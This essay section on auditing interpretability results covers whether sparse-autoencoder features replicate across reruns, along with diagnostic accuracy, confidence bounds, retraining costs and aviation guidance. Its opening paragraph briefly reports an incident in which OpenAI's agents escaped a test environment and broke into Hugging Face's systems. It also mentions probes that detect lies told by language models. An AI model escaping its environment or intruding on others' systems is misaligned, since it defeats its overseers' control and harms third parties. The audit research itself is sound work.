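Real audits allow little retraining of either kind. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not have computed most of the diagnostics for it, let alone retrained it.

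Goyal and colleagues argue that access, data and compute can sometimes replace one another. They vary all three in simulated audits and look for combinations that work equally well. In one simulation, the auditor trains a small network, called a probe, to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to the last hidden layer was crucial, while more data and compute helped only modestly. If researchers added the number of training seeds as a fourth resource, they could measure how many reruns a good diagnostic replaces.

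### The diagnostics compared

The table compares the main diagnostics. Some require "multi-seed labels", which are records of which structures replicated in earlier reruns.

| Structure and diagnostic | What researchers reran | Score against reruns | Cost | Multi-seed labels | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons: weight norm, kurtosis, firing rate | Language model | Group differences only | One pass over some text | No | Universal neurons are so rare that most flags would be wrong |
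| SAE features: neighbor crowding | SAE | AUROC 0.816 | Comparing the decoder vectors | No | AUROC fell to 0.698 on GPT-2 |
| SAE features: six statistics | SAE | AUROC 0.869 | 1.3 million tokens of text | Yes, once | AUROC of 0.414 on GPT-2 without rescaling |
| SAE features: classifier on decoder vectors | SAE | F1 of 0.67–0.73 | Almost none once fitted | Yes, many | Cannot be used on a model of another width |
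| Circuits: bootstrap | Circuit search only | None | 100 searches | No | A stable circuit may exist in only one model |
| Predictions: local ensembles | Small networks | Correlation of 0.50–0.87, after averaging over 20 networks | Finding and storing the steep directions | No | Gave some unfamiliar images lower scores although retrained networks disagreed more about them |
| Predictions: dropout | Small networks and image classifiers | None for individual inputs | Under 4% of retraining | To choose the settings | Too much conflict on numerical records, too little on images |
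| Predictions: test error | Image classifiers | Close on CIFAR-10, 58% too high on ImageNet | A labeled test set | No | Does not identify which inputs will change |
| Attention heads: depth | Small transformers | Layer averages only | None | No | Cannot rank heads within a layer |
| Whole networks: sharpness | Image classifiers | Averages for training conditions only | Some extra passes over the data | No | The trend reverses between measures |
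| Whole language models: weight statistics | Language model | Explained 3–99% of the variation in final scores | Saved checkpoints | Yes | One failed run accounts for most of the best result |

Only the SAE rows contain scores that researchers computed from one run and checked feature by feature against other runs. The language model was frozen in those experiments, so the best-tested diagnostics help determine whether a feature is an artifact of the SAE. There is much less evidence about which findings will carry over to a retrained model.

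### From AUROC to decisions

The AUROC of 0.869 comes from Lim and colleagues, who combined six statistics on Pythia-70M. It measures how well the classifier ranks features, but an auditor has to decide which ones to trust. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about the scores. Suppose that the scores of stable features and unstable features both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

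$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. An AUROC of 0.869 gives a $d$ of 1.59. With a cut-off halfway between the two averages, the classifier labels $\Phi(d/2)$ of each group correctly, or about 79%. Lim and colleagues gave the two groups equal total weight when they fitted the classifier, so its default cut-off should be near this halfway point.

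About 76% of their labeled features were stable. For 1,000 such features, the results would be:

| | Stable | Unstable | Share of predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted stable | 597 | 51 | 92% |
| Predicted unstable | 163 | 189 | 54% |

The classifier is useful for finding stable features, since 92% of the features it predicts to be stable are stable, compared with 76% of all features. Its predictions of "unstable" are little better than a coin flip, and its overall accuracy of about 79% is only slightly better than that of calling every feature stable.

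These figures depend heavily on how common stable features are, as in the earlier example with universal neurons. They also depend on where the classifier comes from. An auditor would probably have to use one fitted on another model, as Lim and colleagues did when they applied theirs to GPT-2. The next table applies the same calculation to four cases. The last two rows assume 20%, which is close to the 16% of active features that were stable at a $k$ of 256.

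| Case | AUROC | Stable features | "Stable" is right | "Unstable" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, $k = 64$ | 0.869 | 76% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-2, classifier from Pythia-70M | 0.772 | 72% | 86% | 48% |
| Same AUROC, few stable features | 0.869 | 20% | 48% | 94% |
| Pythia-70M, $k = 256$ | 0.708 | 20% | 32% | 88% |

In the last case, two thirds of the features the classifier selects would be unstable. An auditor with a single SAE does not know what share of its features are stable, so they cannot tell which row applies.

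A stricter cut-off makes predictions of "stable" more reliable but applies them to fewer features. In the first case, an auditor who wanted 95% of these predictions to be right could keep about 63% of the stable features, while one who wanted 99% could keep only about 17%. The 17% figure is especially uncertain because it depends on the tails of the distributions, where the assumption of normality is least reliable.

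All these percentages are also somewhat optimistic, because they leave out the features that matched in only one of the two other runs, about 150 for every 1,000 labeled features. If the classifier predicted that half of those omitted features were stable, the share of "stable" predictions that matched in both runs would fall from 92% to about 83%.

### What retraining buys

Retraining the SAE tests a feature directly, but a few reruns prove less than one might expect. Gerasimov and colleagues treat the reruns as independent trials in which a feature has the same probability $p$ of reappearing each time. As in the earlier calculation of failure rates, setting the chance of a perfect record in $N$ reruns, $p^N$, to 5% gives a 95% lower bound on $p$:

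$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/N}$$

The bound is lower if the feature is missing from one of the reruns:

| Reruns | Lower bound, found in all | Lower bound, missing from one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

To show with 95% confidence that a feature meets Gerasimov and colleagues' stability standard, a replication probability of 0.95, an audit needs 59 reruns if the feature appears in all of them, or 93 if it is missing from one. Two matches were enough for the "stable" label in Lim and colleagues' main experiments, but at the same confidence level they rule out only probabilities below 0.22.

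That bound assumes the auditor knows nothing else about the feature. In practice, the auditor can get some idea of what to expect from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that many features reappeared in nearly every run. As a rough model of their main experiment, suppose that 50% of features have a reappearance probability of 0.99, 41% have a probability of 0.6, and 9% have a probability of 0.01. A feature that has matched in two reruns then has a 77% chance of belonging to the first group and a 90% chance of matching in a third rerun. After four matches, these figures rise to 90% and 95%. Two or four reruns are quite informative, then, if the auditor's SAE behaves like theirs. But an auditor can't assume that it will, because the share of unstable features varied from about 3% to 47% between layers and models.

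The bound also assumes that the feature was chosen before the reruns. If an auditor searches a whole dictionary for features that matched in every rerun, some will have done so by chance. Among 1,000 features with a reappearance probability of 0.47, about 50 would match in all four reruns. An auditor can avoid this problem by listing the features that matter before the reruns, or by using new reruns to test the ones that passed.

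Reruns only test the choices that vary between them, so a feature that matched in 59 SAEs trained with the same data order might not reappear if the order changed. Even so, one rerun is a better test than any of the single-run diagnostics. By definition, a stable feature has at least a 95% chance of matching in the next SAE, and an unstable one has at most a 5% chance. If 76% of features are stable and the rest are unstable, a feature that matches is stable at least 98% of the time, and one that doesn't match is unstable at least 86% of the time. For Lim and colleagues' classifier, the figures were 92% and 54%. Both sets of figures leave out the features between stable and unstable, which neither method classifies well. A rerun also tests every feature in the dictionary at once, so an auditor who has the budget for one has little need to predict its results.

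### What a rerun costs

Whether an audit budget covers a rerun depends on what has to be retrained. Published figures for training compute are scarce, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives one for cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs. These transcoders use sparse features to reproduce what a model's neurons do, and a feature in one layer can contribute to every later layer. Training a full set for Google's language model Gemma 2 9B took about 3,844 hours on H100 chips.

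This figure gives an estimate of the compute needed to train an ordinary SAE. For a model with $L$ layers, the transcoders need $L$ encoders and $L(L+1)/2$ decoders. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so its transcoders have 945 large matrices, while an SAE for one layer has two. If compute is proportional to the number of matrices, an SAE with as many features per layer, trained on the same amount of text, would take about 8 hours. The auditor would also need to run the language model to produce the activations, but several SAEs can share these.

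For language models, a common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Pythia-70M has 70 million parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so training it takes about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations. That is about 70 hours on one H100 running at half its maximum speed. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, which by the same rule would take roughly 250,000 hours. The table assumes a price of $3 per hour:

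| What to retrain | H100 hours per run | Cost per run | Runs within 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 9B | 8 | $24 | 120 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 | $210 | 14 |
| Cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 9B | 3,844 | $11,500 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 250,000 | $750,000 | 0 |

These rough estimates leave out staff time, failed runs and the search for good training settings, but the gaps are so large that even big errors wouldn't change the conclusion. Retraining an SAE for one layer costs less than paying a researcher for an hour, while most auditors can't afford to retrain even a medium-sized language model. The largest current models take far more compute to train than Gemma 2 9B.

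Single-run diagnostics would save the most money where retraining is most expensive, but researchers have tested them least in those cases. The evidence is strongest for SAE features, where auditors can usually retrain instead of relying on a diagnostic. Cross-layer transcoders fall between these cases in cost and are expensive enough to retrain for a reliable diagnostic to be useful, but Lim and colleagues tested theirs only on TopK SAEs.

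Even an auditor with enough money may be unable to retrain, for example if a company shares a finished SAE but not the activations needed to train another. The auditor could still compute crowding, which requires only the decoder vectors.

### A staged budget

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 H100 hours to examine a model the size of Gemma 2 9B. After training one SAE, the auditor finds 40 features that seem related to deception and wants to know which to rely on.

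The auditor can start by ranking all the features by neighbor crowding, which takes about a second of compute. The ranking helps decide which features to study first, but it is a poor reason to discard any. If the 40 features resemble those in Pythia-70M, about 30 are stable and 10 are not. Even the full classifier, with its AUROC of 0.869, would label about 14 of them unstable, and 6 or 7 of those would actually be stable, possibly including the feature that matters most to the audit.

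Next, the auditor can train ten more SAEs with different initial weights and data orders, which takes about 80 hours plus the time to run the language model. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.99 has a 90% chance of matching in all ten, while one with a probability of 0.6 has less than a 1% chance. The auditor should also check that the matches for features supporting the audit's main claims fire on the same text and have similar effects when removed. A feature that fails to match but clearly changes the model's behavior still belongs in the audit's findings, described as a direction that one SAE happened to isolate.

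If the audit also makes claims about future models, the auditor has to look at retrained language models. Using existing ones, such as the fifty Pythia runs that van der Wal and colleagues assembled, takes the least compute. Training ten new models the size of Pythia-70M, perhaps on a sample of the developer's own data, would take another 700 hours. That brings the total to about 780 hours and leaves some of the budget for testing the effects of features.

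Small models are an imperfect substitute. A model with 70 million parameters may be unable to deceive anyone, so the absence of a matching feature there would mean little. A match would be more informative, but it still would not show that the feature will survive in a larger model. The auditor could also reset a few layers of the large model and train it further, as Zhao and colleagues did. This costs much less than full retraining but only approximates an independent run.

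Retraining the full model once would take 250 times the auditor's budget, and if a feature reappeared in that run, the lower bound on its replication rate would be only 0.05. Fifty-nine runs would take about 15 million hours. Only the developer could consider this, and probably only to support a claim about the training process, such as that it rarely produces a certain dangerous behavior.

It would be more practical to treat the developer's next model as a rerun. Developers train new versions anyway, so an auditor who records in advance which findings should carry over can check them at little extra cost. New versions usually differ in data and size as well as seed, so a failure to replicate would have several possible explanations, but a success would be stronger evidence than a match in a model that differs only in seed.

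### What audits and guidance ask for

Some recent work repeats the parts of an audit that take little compute. Goyal and colleagues averaged results over 64 runs, one for each combination of eight data seeds and eight probe seeds. This was feasible because their probes are tiny, with at most 30,000 parameters in the lie-detection experiments.

*CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmark scores, shows what a few extra seeds can add. To check that the method detects leaked test questions, the researchers trained four models on leaked questions from GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They then repeated the training with three new seeds per model, for twelve extra runs. Their main estimate moved by only one percentage point. The leak's effect on reworded questions that the models had not seen also persisted, with an interval of 0.125 to 0.260. The extra seeds showed that the main estimate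 was not an accident of one training run, though they did not make it more precise.

Guidance for interpretability research increasingly recommends using several seeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* advises researchers to report how stable SAE features are across seeds, along with how well the SAE reconstructs activations. It also recommends reporting findings that hold across all seeds separately from those specific to one. It sets no minimum number of seeds and acknowledges that a full evaluation could be too resource-intensive for large studies. Méloux and colleagues are more specific about circuits, with 100 bootstrap datasets and a tentative threshold of 0.8, but their procedure involves no retraining.

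EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, addresses retraining directly in its 2024 guidance for companies that want to use machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. In one objective, EASA asks applicants to analyze the stability of the learning algorithm, meaning how much the result changes when the training data changes. Applicants may also consider other sources of instability, including random initialization. A separate objective covers the stability of the trained model, such as its response to sensor noise. An applicant could meet this second objective by testing one model, but the first concerns what happens when training is repeated.

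The guidance does not specify how many training runs an applicant needs or how similar their results must be, and it does not mention predicting stability from a single run. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed new issue of the guidance that extends it to more autonomous systems and to reinforcement learning, and accepted comments until August 12, 2026.
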